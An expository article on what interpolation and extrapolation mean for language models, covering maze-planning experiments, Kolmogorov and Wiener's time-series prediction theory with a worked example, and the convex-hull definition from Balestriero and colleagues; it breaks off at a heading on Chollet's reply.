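# Extrapolation and interpolation in language models, and what extrapolation shows about learned planning

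## Language models, training data and what counts as new

In research on language models, interpolation usually means success on new problems that resemble those in the training data, and extrapolation means success on new problems that differ from them significantly. Researchers care about the difference because a model can solve familiar problems in several ways, including recall, and fewer of those ways still work when the problems change. *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposes extrapolation as a test for a cognitive map, a representation of an environment that allows a model to plan routes before acting.

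Their task was a maze described in words. In one of their samples, which serves as a running example, the grid has four columns and three rows, with squares numbered from (0,0) to (3,2). An agent starts at (0,0) and has to reach (3,2). Squares (1,1) and (2,2) are walls, and (3,0) is a pit. Moving right adds one to the first coordinate, and moving up adds one to the second. The only route that works is right, right, up, right, up.

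### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network that handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole sequence is then the product of these predictions, as Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, set out:

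$$P(X_1,\dots,X_L)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}P(X_t\mid X_1,\dots,X_{t-1})$$

The model writes by drawing one token from its prediction, appending it to the text and predicting again. A model that answers the maze question produces the first "right" this way, then the second, and so on. The procedure doesn't require it to work out the last move before it produces the first.

Training adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of the connections between its units) to improve its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, divides training into stages. In pretraining, developers run the network through billions or trillions of examples to produce a base model. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a chosen dataset, such as 50,000 mazes with their solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the training procedure rewards the good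 ones. If the task is a maze, a short program can check the answers. A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, such as a list of the squares along a path through the maze. Developers now train many models to write long chains of thought.

### Planning and recall

Planning means choosing actions by working out their consequences. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), a work on reasoning in language models, describes it as mentally simulating future possibilities before acting. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally using a set of states, a set of actions, a goal, a cost to keep low, and a transition rule $s_{t+1}=T(s_t,a_t)$ that gives the state following each action. In the maze, the states are the squares, and the transition rule gives (2,1) as the result of moving up from (2,0). A planner can use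 this rule to reject going up at the start, which leads through (0,1) and (0,2) to (1,2), where walls block further progress. It can also reject a third step to the right, which ends in the pit.

A system that has stored "right, right, up, right, up" beside the description of this maze gives the same answer and never applies the transition rule. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, compares pure memorisation to a lookup table, which grows with every example, and contrasts it with a rule that compresses the examples. A rule $H$ compresses the data $D$ if

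$$L(H)+L(D\mid H)<L(D)$$

where $L(H)$ is the length of the rule, $L(D\mid H)$ the length of whatever the rule leaves unexplained, and $L(D)$ the length of the plain list. The rules of the maze fit in a few lines, however many mazes the list contains.

A system that has stored the route and a system that plans give the same answer on the stored maze. If the wall moves from (1,1) to (1,0), the stored route runs into it at the first step, while a planner finds the new shortest route: up, right, right, right, up.

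Compression alone does not show that a model has learned the structure of a task. Freeborn points out that shortcuts compress too, because a short rule can fit the training data and still miss that structure. For example, the rule "step towards the goal unless something is in the way" would solve a fair number of small mazes without lookahead.

A single model may also plan on some tasks and improvise on others. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) proposes a falsifiable definition of planning, under which the network must encode a token it has yet to write, and that encoding must influence the tokens written before that one. By this definition, Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, planned on some programming tasks and improvised on others, with no clear pattern. It sometimes planned towards a wrong answer. Whether an answer is correct therefore does not show whether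 the model planned.

### New in what respect?

Kim and colleagues define interpolation as performance in environments similar to the training distribution, and extrapolation as performance in novel, significantly different ones. The training distribution is the probabilities with which different examples appear in the training data. From here on, both terms have these meanings unless qualified. "Significantly different" is imprecise, because problems can differ in many respects and a model may cope with one change but not another. In their own experiment, Kim and colleagues separated the two by grid size. If the training grids go up to $n \times n$, a test grid counts as interpolation when neither side exceeds $n$, and as extrapolation otherwise.

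The small maze can change in ways other than size. Moving a wall changes the layout but not the size. The route can also get longer without the grid getting larger. Crossing an open 20×20 grid from corner to corner takes 38 moves, whereas a 10×10 grid whose walls force the route to snake back and forth can take 54. A model trained on 10×10 grids that solves a 20×20 grid may therefore be finding a shorter route than some that its training grids could have contained. The wording of the problem can also change while the maze stays the same.

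Experiments confirm that success along one axis does not reliably predict success along the others. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) tested two networks that other groups had trained on pictures of 9×9 mazes. The networks, which are not language models, solve a maze by applying the same block of computation repeatedly. With enough repetitions, one of them solved every test maze up to 99×99. In all the training mazes, the starting square had exactly one open neighbour. When it could have more than one, the same network's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and the other network's fell to 94%. Mazes with loops, also absent from training, greatly reduced both networks' accuracy, and further repetitions did not help.

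Tong and colleagues found that small language models trained on route-finding succeeded more than 90% of the time on maps absent from their training data, but their success rate fell sharply on routes longer than those in training.

*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests released models on the same mazes written in two forms, as lists of connections between squares, such as "(0,0) <--> (0,1)", and as grids of characters with "#" for walls. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, writing a chain of thought, solved 86% of fifty 5×5 mazes from the lists and 34% from the grids. Both forms describe the same routes, so this large gap is evidence that the model is sensitive to wording. It is not clear evidence of a failure to extrapolate, because nobody outside Google knows which form was more common in the model's training data. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers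 and colleagues, 2019) tests a related principle, substitutivity, by swapping a word for a synonym and checking whether a model's output stays the same.

Measuring the overall difference between training and test data with a single number does not remove the need to describe it along separate axes. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of examples. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If the training mazes are no larger than 10×10, a test set of 11×11 mazes and a test set of 1000×1000 mazes are both at distance 1 from the training data, so the measure does not distinguish a small extrapolation from a large one. Zhao and colleagues then divide the difference into three axes: task,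 length and format.

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of tests in language processing, sorts studies along five axes that cover study design as well as data. One axis is the source of the shift between training and test data, which determines how much control the experimenter has over both.

A 10×10 grid that starts at (0,0) has no squares such as (15,12), so a model trained only on such grids might fail on a 20×20 grid merely because its training mazes never included those numbers. Kim and colleagues placed each training grid at a random position within the range 0 to 19, so that the numbers were familiar and only the size was new.

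### Inside and outside the support

The support of a training distribution is the set of examples it can produce. Kim and colleagues, for example, used a program that generated training mazes with sides of 2 to 10 squares. An 8×9 maze that the program could have generated but didn't is unseen, yet still inside the support. An 11×11 maze is outside the support because the program could never generate one.

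The support of the training distribution contains many unseen examples. A 10×10 grid has $2^{100}$ possible wall arrangements, about $10^{30}$. Kim and colleagues kept only mazes with exactly one valid route, which removes most of these, but 50,000 training examples still cover a tiny fraction of the rest. Good results on unseen mazes of the training sizes therefore rule out a pure lookup table, but the model could still be using shortcuts, which can work across the whole support.

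A problem is either inside the support or outside it, but being "significantly different" from the training data is a matter of degree, so a problem can meet one criterion without the other. The snaking 54-move maze might lie inside the support but be so rare that a model has effectively no practice with anything like it. A 10×11 maze with a three-move route lies outside the support but is easy. The most informative tests use problems that lie far outside the support along an axis that the experimenter can name.

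Some authors use "support" more narrowly. Cen and colleagues define the training support as the set of sequences the model observed in pretraining, and count only prompts at distance zero from that set as interpolation. Almost every real prompt is then extrapolation, because, as they note, people rarely type exactly what the training data contained. This definition suits their mathematics, but it puts the unseen 8×9 maze and the 1000×1000 maze in the same class. Below, "support" means the wider set of everything the training distribution could have produced.

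The support of the training data also depends on the stage of training. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, which Meta had already pretrained on a huge body of text, so their 10×10 limit applies only to the fine-tuning data. Tong and colleagues trained their models from scratch and knew everything in the training data. They deliberately included random walks over all the maps, including the later test maps, in the pretraining data, because a model that had never encountered a map's squares could not know which of them are neighbours. The test maps were therefore "unseen" only in the sense that the training data contained no shortest routes on them.

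### New combinations and longer chains

In compositional extrapolation, the test problems combine known parts in ways that did not appear in training. It has two forms, for which Hupkes and colleagues use the names from linguistics and philosophy.

Systematicity is the ability to recombine known parts and rules. Someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who introduced the term in 1988, contrasted this ability with relying on a dictionary of whole sentences, which would not help with a sentence it didn't list. Hupkes and colleagues test models for systematicity by presenting pairs of words that both occur in training but never together. According to *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (2024), such tests should keep the distribution of the parts similar in training and test data while changing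 the distribution of their combinations. Otherwise a model might fail only because it did not know the parts.

Zhao and colleagues built a letter puzzle that illustrates the difference between a new combination of known operations and a new operation. One operation shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so that APPLE becomes PPLEA. If training covers shift-then-shift, shift-then-move and move-then-shift, then move-then-move is a new combination of operations the model has already seen. But if training covers only shift-then-shift, move-then-move requires an operation that the model has never encountered and cannot produce by recombining what it has learned.

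Hupkes and colleagues also caution that success on sequences outside the training set shows little about which parts a model builds its answers from, or by what rule, since any model that succeeds must be using some parts and some rule. They consider it more interesting to ask whether these match the parts and rules that underlie the data.

Productivity is the ability to handle lengths beyond those seen in training. Language users have finite memories, yet there seems to be no longest sentence, so some procedure must generate new sentences from a finite store. Researchers usually test productivity by training a model on short sequences and testing it on longer ones. The maze version is length scaling, in which every test route needs more steps than the longest training route. Length scaling counts as recombination because shortest routes have a property that Tong and colleagues call composability.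 If square $k$ lies on a shortest route from $i$ to $j$, then a shortest route from $i$ to $k$ followed by a shortest route from $k$ to $j$ is a shortest route from $i$ to $j$. A model may therefore already be able to find the pieces of a 30-move route, in which case it only has to join them correctly.

A larger grid often has both new arrangements of walls and longer routes through them, so a score that depends on grid size alone cannot separate these two kinds of novelty.

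### Four meanings of the same words

The definition based on novel environments differs from older ones. Kim and colleagues mention two, one from time-series analysis and one from geometry. In the geometric definition, a model interpolates inside the convex hull of the training data (the set of all weighted averages of the training points) and extrapolates outside it. Freeborn also describes the "interpolation threshold", the point at which a model becomes flexible enough to reach zero error on its training data. In this usage, interpolation refers only to how well a model fits its training examples.

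| Sense | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Time series | Estimating a value between known observations | Predicting values after the last observation |
| Convex hull | The new input is a weighted average of training inputs | The new input is not a weighted average of training inputs |
| Zero training error ("interpolating the data") | The model fits every training example exactly | No counterpart |
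| Novel environments (the meaning without a qualifier) | Performance on problems similar to the training distribution | Performance on problems significantly different from the training problems |

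## Extrapolation in time series: predicting the next value or filling a gap

In time series, extrapolation means predicting a later value, and interpolation means filling a gap between known values. The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov worked out the smallest achievable error for each task in *Interpolation und Extrapolation von stationären zufälligen Folgen* ("Interpolation and extrapolation of stationary random sequences", 1941). The American mathematician Norbert Wiener independently worked on many of the same problems in *Extrapolation, Interpolation, and Smoothing of Stationary Time Series*, a classified wartime report published as a book in 1949.

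The position of the unknown value distinguishes the two tasks, however unusual that value or the series around it is.

### Stationary series and spectral density

Both tasks need some link between the known values and the unknown one, and Kolmogorov and Wiener provided it by assuming that the series is stationary. The values of a stationary series vary, but their mean and variance are the same at all times, and the covariance between two values (a measure of how far they move together) depends only on how many steps apart they are. A shop's monthly sales are not stationary if the shop is growing. *Stationary Processes*, a textbook chapter, explains that anyone who wants to predict has to assume that something does not vary with time. Even someone who extends a straight line on a graph assumes that the slope will stay constant.

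For a series with mean zero, a linear predictor estimates $X_t$ as a weighted sum of earlier values, $a_1X_{t-1}+a_2X_{t-2}+\dots+a_nX_{t-n}$. As *From Least Squares to Signal Processing and Particle Filtering* (2017) explains, Kolmogorov chose the weights that minimise the average squared error and found the limit of that error as $n$ grows. To fill a gap, he did the same with the $n$ values on each side. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) describes the early definitions of interpolation and extrapolation as applying to Gaussian processes, whose values follow a joint normal distribution, but the linear theory requires only a stationary series with finite variance.

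Kolmogorov's results use the spectral density $f(\lambda)$, which divides the variance of the series among frequencies $\lambda$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. If $f$ is high near zero, slow swings dominate. If it is high near $\pi$, the series tends to flip up and down from one step to the next. The link with the covariance $\gamma_k$ between values $k$ steps apart is

$$\gamma_k=\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}e^{ik\lambda}f(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

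Setting $k=0$ shows that the total area under $f$ is the variance.

### The two error formulas

With the whole past available, the smallest average squared error for the next value is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{predict}}=2\pi\exp\left(\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\log f(\lambda)\,d\lambda\right)$$

and with every value except one available, the smallest error for the missing value is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{gap}}=2\pi\left(\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\frac{1}{f(\lambda)}\,d\lambda\right)^{-1}$$

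The prediction error is $2\pi$ times the geometric mean of the spectral density $f$ (the exponential of the average logarithm). The gap-filling error is $2\pi$ times its harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal). Kasahara, Pourahmadi and Inoue (2007), in *Applications of a finite-dimensional duality principle to some prediction problems*, give both formulas without the $2\pi$ because their $f$ already includes it. Bingham (2011), in *Szegö's Theorem and its Probabilistic Descendants*, notes the same difference between his prediction formula and a standard textbook's.

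The ordinary average of $f$ fits the pattern too. Multiplied by $2\pi$ it gives the variance, which is the error of someone who has no data and always guesses the mean. A harmonic mean never exceeds a geometric mean, and a geometric mean never exceeds an ordinary one, so

$$\sigma^2_{\text{gap}}\le\sigma^2_{\text{predict}}\le\gamma_0$$

Gap-filling is therefore never harder than prediction. This also follows without formulas, because someone filling a gap can always ignore the later values and predict from the earlier ones. The three errors are equal only if $f$ is flat, which means that values at different times are uncorrelated and a linear predictor can do no better than predicting the mean.

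### A worked example

Take the series

$$x_t=0.9\,x_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

where the $\varepsilon_t$ are uncorrelated noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1. Each value is nine tenths of the previous one plus a fresh shock. Ibragimov, Kabluchko and Lifshits (2016), in *Some extensions of linear approximation and prediction problems for stationary processes*, derive the spectral density of such a series, which here is

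$$f(\lambda)=\frac{1}{2\pi\,|1-0.9e^{-i\lambda}|^2}=\frac{1}{2\pi\,(1.81-1.8\cos\lambda)}$$

This is about 15.9 at frequency zero and 0.04 at frequency $\pi$, so the series mostly drifts slowly. The cosine in $1/f$ averages to zero, so the average of $1/f$ is $2\pi\times1.81$ and the gap-filling error is $1/1.81$. The logarithm of $|1-0.9e^{-i\lambda}|^2$ also averages to zero, so the geometric mean of $f$ is $1/(2\pi)$ and the prediction error is 1.

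| Known values | Best linear estimate of $x_t$ | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $1/(1-0.81)=5.26$ |
| All earlier values | $0.9\,x_{t-1}$ | 1 |
| All earlier and later values | $0.497\,(x_{t-1}+x_{t+1})$ | $1/(1+0.81)=0.55$ |

If the neighbouring values are 2 and 3, the prediction from the past alone is 1.8 and the gap-filling estimate is 2.49.

We can derive the same errors without using frequencies. The past contains no information about the new shock $\varepsilon_t$, so no predictor can have an error below 1. When filling a gap, we also know $x_{t+1}$. Dividing it by 0.9 gives another estimate of $x_t$, with error $1/0.81$. The errors of the two estimates are uncorrelated, so their precisions (the reciprocals of the errors) add up to $1+0.81$, and the combined error is $1/1.81$. Maravall and Peña (1996) reach the same result by another method in *Missing Observations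 and Additive Outliers in Time Series Models*.

In this series only the two immediate neighbours of the gap matter. Kasahara and colleagues discuss the general case, in which a forecaster has the whole past and the first $n$ values after the gap. Rozanov listed this case as an open problem in 1967, and Nakazi solved it in 1984. The error is $1/(a_0^2+a_1^2+\dots+a_n^2)$, where the $a_k$ are the weights that recover the noise (scaled to variance 1) from the series. Here the noise is $x_t-0.9x_{t-1}$, so $a_0=1$, $a_1=-0.9$ and the other weights are zero. With $n=0$ the formula gives the prediction error, 1. With $n=1$ it gives 0.55, and further values do not reduce the error.

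Prediction error grows as the forecast reaches further ahead. For this series it is 1 at one step, 1.81 at two and 2.47 at three, and it climbs towards 5.26, the level at which past values no longer help. This happens even though the forecaster knows the rule exactly and the rule never changes, so error that grows with distance does not by itself show that a predictor has met something new.

Filling a gap can be slightly more accurate than predicting the next value, or it can be exact. Maravall and Peña compared the two for a standard model of monthly economic data with a trend and seasons. Depending on the model's two parameters, the typical error in filling a gap (the square root of the average squared error) ranged from 7% to 95% of the typical error in predicting one month ahead. The gap-filling error is 0 for the changes in pure noise, $x_t=\varepsilon_t-\varepsilon_{t-1}$, which have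 a variance of 2 and a prediction error of 1. When a long run of these values is added up, all the noise terms cancel except the first and last, so a missing value must be close to minus the sum of the others. Averaging over runs of different lengths removes the remaining error.

Maravall and Peña also show that gap-filling works for some series that are not stationary. If 0.9 in the example becomes 1, the series is a random walk, which wanders without limit and has no fixed variance. The best estimate of a missing value is then the average of its neighbours, with an error of 0.5. This estimate still depends on the steps of the walk having constant statistics.

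### Next words and missing words

In the time-series sense, a next-token model extrapolates at every step. A masked-word model interpolates, because it learns to estimate hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. Google's BERT, released in 2018, is the best-known example.

The maze from the previous section shows why the words after a gap help a model fill it. Suppose a model has "right, right" and has to give the third move. The agent is at (2,0), and the model needs to avoid the pit at (3,0). Now suppose it has to fill the blank in "right, right, blank, right, up". The goal is three squares to the right of the start and two squares above it. The visible moves are three rights and one up, so the model can find the missing "up" by counting, without considering the walls or the pit.

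The two error formulas do not apply directly to language because tokens are not numbers, but another form of the inequality holds for uncertainty about a word, which information theory measures in bits. If the probabilities are correct, extra context cannot increase this uncertainty on average. A real masked-word model only approximates those probabilities, so it could still do worse than a good next-token model.

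Whether a model extrapolates in the time-series sense does not depend on whether the text is new. A next-token model that recites a memorized solution to a training maze is extrapolating in this sense, but in the novel-environment sense it is interpolating at most. A masked-word model that fills in one move of a route through a maze far larger than any in its training data is interpolating in the time-series sense and extrapolating in the novel-environment sense. So language models do extrapolate in the older, time-series sense whenever they write, but this is not evidence that they can plan.

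### What happens when the statistics change

Bingham calls stationarity a strong restriction that real series are unlikely to satisfy exactly, and mentions the econometrician Clive Granger, who showed that methods designed for stationary data can give misleading conclusions when applied to other data. Text is hardly stationary either, since a letter, for example, opens and closes differently. A language model can adjust for this because it learns what usually comes at the start and end of a text. The closer counterpart of stationarity is the assumption that new texts come from the training distribution, which extrapolation in the novel-environment sense drops.

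In the worked example, suppose that a forecaster has learned the rule $0.9\,x_{t-1}$, and that the series then changes so that each value is $-0.9$ times the previous one plus noise. The new series has the same variance as the old one, and someone who knew the new rule could predict it with the same error of 1. With the old rule, the error is 18.05, more than three times that of always guessing zero. The old gap-filling rule does even worse, with an error of 19.4, although gap-filling is never harder than prediction when the statistics are known and constant.

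Kolmogorov's formulas give the lowest possible prediction error for a single process whose statistics stay constant, so we cannot use them to predict how well a model trained on 10×10 mazes will do on 20×20 ones. To do well on the larger mazes, the model has to have learned something that is the same at both sizes, such as the rules for moving through a maze.

### From fire control to language models

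Bingham traces Wiener's work on prediction to the problem of automatically aiming anti-aircraft guns, which have to point at where an aircraft will be when the shell arrives. Cao (2025), in *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate*, follows the idea from there to chatbots. By Wiener's account, he began in the early winter of 1940 and hardly knew of Kolmogorov's work until the last week of 1941, when his own paper was nearly complete. He explained the overlap with Kolmogorov by calling prediction "the next thing on the agenda" for the theory of random processes.

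Wiener also claimed that Kolmogorov had found only the smallest possible error, whereas he himself had found the predictor that achieves it. But *From Least Squares to Signal Processing and Particle Filtering* credits Kolmogorov with finding the predictor's weights as well.

In the same wartime report, Wiener treated a message as a time series, a set of measurable quantities spread out in time, so the mathematics for the path of an aircraft also applied to a telephone signal. Cao sees language models, which extend a text token by token, as a continuation of this idea. On this view, a chatbot that invents a reference is extrapolating, because it continues the text with a likely author, title and journal.

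The resemblance is real, but Cao offers little evidence that Wiener's predictor influenced the people who built language models. Cao links Kolmogorov to modern deep learning mainly through his later work on compression, and says that computer scientists have only recently taken an interest in extrapolation. Cao's explanation of invented references also confuses two meanings of extrapolation. Cao credits Wiener with distinguishing predictions beyond the training data from predictions within it, but Wiener's problem was to predict future values of a series whose statistics stay the same. A chatbot produces both real and invented references by next-token prediction, so extrapolation in Wiener's sense cannot explain why some are false. Elsewhere Cao defines extrapolation as estimation beyond the range of known values, which is closer to the later convex-hull definition.

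## Extrapolation as lying outside the convex hull of the data

In the geometric sense, a model interpolates when a new input is a weighted average of its training inputs, and extrapolates otherwise. Balestriero and colleagues used this definition to argue that models almost never interpolate on datasets with more than about 100 dimensions. If they are right, an ordinary photo classifier extrapolates on nearly every new photo. That is no reason to think the classifier plans, so extrapolation in this sense is not evidence of planning.

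### Inside and outside a square

The definition applies to any data that we can write as lists of numbers. Laura Ruis (2021), in a blog post explaining the paper, uses four training points at the corners of a square: (1,1), (2,1), (2,2) and (1,2). A point $x$ lies in the convex hull of the training points $x_1,\dots,x_N$ if there are weights $\lambda_i$ such that

$$x=\lambda_1x_1+\dots+\lambda_Nx_N,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\qquad \lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_N=1$$

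Here the hull is the square, including its edges. The point (1.5, 1.5) is inside because it is the average of the four corners. The point (2.5, 2) is outside because no average of ones and twos can reach 2.5.

The definition does not depend on distance. The point (2.01, 1.5) is just outside the square, but it counts as extrapolation, as would a point a mile away. If the square were a mile wide, its centre would count as interpolation even though the nearest training point would be more than half a mile away.

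Ruis also gives a reason to expect a smaller share of new points to land inside the convex hull as the number of dimensions grows. If new points are spread evenly between 0 and 3 in each coordinate, one in nine lands in the square. In three dimensions the square becomes a cube, and one in 27 lands inside, even though the number of training points at the corners has risen from four to eight. In ten dimensions there are 1,024 corners, and one new point in 59,049 lands inside.

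### Why new points land outside

The effect is even stronger when the training points are scattered at random. Suppose $N$ training points are drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, and a new point $x$ is at distance $r$ from the centre. The plane through $x$ perpendicular to the line from the centre to $x$ cuts a cap off the ball. If the cap contains no training points, they are all on the centre's side of the plane, and so are all their weighted averages. Since $x$ is on the plane, it is outside the hull.

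The cap is small. By Pythagoras, its rim is at distance $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ from $x$, and no other point of the cap is further away, so the whole cap fits inside a ball of that radius around $x$. Volume in $d$ dimensions grows as the $d$-th power of the radius. The cap therefore takes up at most $(1-r^2)^{d/2}$ of the original ball, which is also the most that any one training point's chance of landing in it can be. With $N$ training points,

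$$P(x\text{ is in the hull})\le N(1-r^2)^{d/2}$$

For $d=100$, $r=0.9$ and a billion training points, this is $10^9\times0.19^{50}$, or about $10^{-27}$.

In 100 dimensions, a point at distance 0.9 is unusually close to the centre, so choosing that distance doesn't favour the argument. Only $0.9^{100}$ of the ball's volume, about 0.003%, lies within it, and half the volume lies beyond 0.993. For a new point drawn at random from the whole ball, the chance of landing inside the hull is at most about 2 in 100 billion. This bound counts every point within 0.78 of the centre as inside the hull and uses the formula for the rest.

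In two dimensions the formula gives no such guarantee. With 1,000 training points and $r=0.9$, the bound is 190, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. About 19 of the training points would lie beyond the line through $x$, and $x$ would very probably be inside the hull.

### The theorem and its source

Balestriero and colleagues rest their case on a theorem about data from a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions. As they state it, the number of training points has to exceed

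$$N^*=\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point lies in the hull of $N$ training points tends to 1 if $N$ is larger than $N^*$, and to 0 if $N$ is smaller.

They credit the theorem to a 1988 paper by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi, *On the Shape of the Convex Hull of Random Points*. But Bárány and Füredi answered a different question, which was how many points they could draw uniformly at random from a ball before one of the points fell inside the hull of the others. Until that happens, the points are in convex position.

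The $2^{d/2}$ in their problem comes from the cap argument. Averaged over $x$ in the ball, $(1-r^2)^{d/2}$ is roughly $2^{-d}$, ignoring a factor that grows like $\sqrt d$. With $N$ points, there are about $N^2$ ways to choose one point and another that might lie in its cap. The chance that at least one point is inside the hull of the rest is therefore at most about $N^2/2^d$, which is small when $N$ is well below $2^{d/2}$.

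A single point that happens to fall near the centre is enough to break convex position. A typical new point lies much further out, so it takes more training points to enclose. Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018) worked out this number for several distributions in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes*. It is about $e^{d/2}$ for normally distributed data and about $d^{(d+1)/2}$, which grows faster than any exponential, for points spread evenly through a ball.

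| Question | Approximate threshold | Value at $d=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem as Balestriero and colleagues state it (normal data) | $2^{d/2}/d$ | $10^{13}$ |
| One new point, normal data | $e^{d/2}$ | $5\times10^{21}$ |
| One new point, evenly filled ball | $d^{(d+1)/2}$ | $10^{101}$ |

The theorem is therefore wrong as stated. For $N=1.5^d$, for example, it gives a limit of 1, whereas the result of Bonnet and colleagues gives 0. The error does not weaken the paper's conclusion, because enclosing a new point takes far more data than the theorem implies. The same gap appears in low dimensions, although the thresholds are exact only in the limit. In seven dimensions the stated formula gives fewer than two training points, too few for a hull with any volume. Ruis reads from the paper's own simulation that about 250 are needed for an even chance of enclosing a new point.

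*A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (2020) shows that exponentially many points are needed for every log-concave distribution on a convex body, as well as for balls and Gaussian distributions. Log-concave distributions are a broad family in which the logarithm of the density never curves upwards.

### Test images and network activity

Real images are far from evenly spread, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2020) had already found that most test images in standard datasets lie well outside the hull of the training images. A classifier's accuracy on them therefore depends partly on how it extends its decision boundaries beyond the hull.

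Balestriero and colleagues measured how the share of test images inside the hull changes as the number of dimensions grows. They used images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photos) and ImageNet (larger photos). They varied the number of dimensions up to 147 by either keeping only a patch from the centre of each image or blurring and shrinking the whole image. With both methods, the share fell roughly exponentially and became negligible at far fewer dimensions than the full images have. For ImageNet, 147 dimensions is less than 1% of the full number.

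A network turns pixels into internal activity before classifying an image, so new images might fall between the training images in that activity even if they do not in pixel space. Balestriero and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on the activity of ResNet18, a standard image network, both with random weights and after training on ImageNet. They picked 10, 20 or 30 dimensions of the activity at random and, for comparison, randomly projected the pixels onto the same numbers of dimensions.

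| Test images inside the hull, in 10 / 20 / 30 dimensions | Random projection | Untrained ResNet18 | Trained ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83% / 12% / 0% | 94% / 21% / 0% | 95% / 52% / 14% |
| CIFAR | 89% / 41% / 15% | 88% / 23% / 0% | 92% / 21% / 0% |
| ImageNet | 81% / 48% / 22% | 91% / 30% / 3% | 90% / 26% / 1% |

These percentages are upper limits on the share of points inside the hull in the full space. If a weighted average of the data points matches a new point in every coordinate, it also matches it in any subset of coordinates, so leaving out coordinates can move a point into the hull but never out of it. An image that lies outside the hull in 30 dimensions of the network's activity therefore also lies outside it when all dimensions are included. The MNIST figure for the trained network, 14%, varied a lot with the choice of dimensions.

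A new point can lie outside the hull even when a few numbers are enough to describe the data. On a circle, one number (the angle) locates every point, but a new point on the circle is always outside the hull of the others. Take training points at 30° and 50° on a circle of radius 1, and a new point at 40°. The midpoint of the two training points is at distance 0.985 from the centre, while the new point is at distance 1. Balestriero and colleagues got the same result in simulations with a bent curve through two to seven dimensions. The relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat space that contains all the data. For a circle, that space is a plane, and for a sufficiently bent curve it can be the whole space.

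Their conclusion is partly about the definition of extrapolation. Image models do well on test images that are almost all outside the hull, so being outside it does not predict failure. Their paper ends with a call for a better geometric definition that tracks performance on new data.

### What the definition does to text

The result for text is even stronger and doesn't depend on probability. A common way to turn text into numbers is to use one coordinate for each pair of position and token, set to 1 if that token is at that position and 0 otherwise. If the only tokens are the four moves, the route "right, right, up, right, up" becomes a list of 20 numbers, five of them 1. Every text of a given length is then a corner of a high-dimensional cube.

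A new text lies in the hull only if it copies a training text word for word, because no corner of a cube is an average of other corners. Suppose a new text is a weighted average of training texts. Wherever its encoding has a 0, every training text with a positive weight must also have a 0, since a single 1 would pull the average above 0. Likewise, wherever it has a 1, those training texts must all have a 1. They are therefore identical to the new text.

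Balestriero and colleagues also used the corners of cubes, as a dataset in which every point is certain to lie outside the hull of the rest. They showed that eight popular methods for drawing such data in two dimensions all hide this fact.

Under this definition, a model trained on mazes with sides of up to 10 squares extrapolates on an unseen 8×9 maze, on a 1000×1000 maze, and on a training maze with one comma missing. It interpolates only on exact repeats of training mazes, which it could solve by recall. Cen and colleagues' narrow definition of the support had the same effect.

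Adding training data barely helps bring new texts inside the hull, even when the hull becomes enormous. Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid proved in *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube* that the hull of about $1.213^n$ random corners fills almost all of an $n$-dimensional cube when $n$ is large. In 100 dimensions, this is about 240 million of the roughly $10^{30}$ corners. But every corner outside the sample is still outside the hull. The volume inside the hull consists of mixtures such as "0.3 of *right* and 0.7 of *up*", which are not texts.

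Whether a route lies outside the hull depends on the choice of coordinates, though. If we describe a route by counting its moves, "right, right, up, right, up" becomes 3 rights and 2 ups. That is halfway between a route with 2 rights and 2 ups and one with 4 rights and 2 ups, so it is now inside their hull. But "up, up, right, right, right" has the same coordinates, and it hits a wall in the small maze.

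We could also describe each maze only by its width and height. The training mazes of Kim and colleagues have sides of 2 to 10 squares, so the hull of the training data is the square from (2,2) to (10,10). A maze lies outside it exactly when one of its sides exceeds 10, which is where Kim and colleagues drew the border between interpolation and extrapolation in the novel-environment sense. The geometric definition agrees with theirs for these two coordinates but not for the full text, because most of the text's coordinates have nothing to do with what makes a maze hard.

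Language models replace each token with an embedding, a learned list of numbers. The proof for cube corners does not cover embeddings, because one token's embedding could be an average of others. But GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, uses 768 numbers per token and reads up to 1,024 tokens, so a full-length text is a point in 786,432 dimensions. To be inside the hull, a new text would have to match a weighted average of the texts in the data, with the same weights at every position, so it would be surprising if many were.

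### Chollet's reply: interpolation along a manifold

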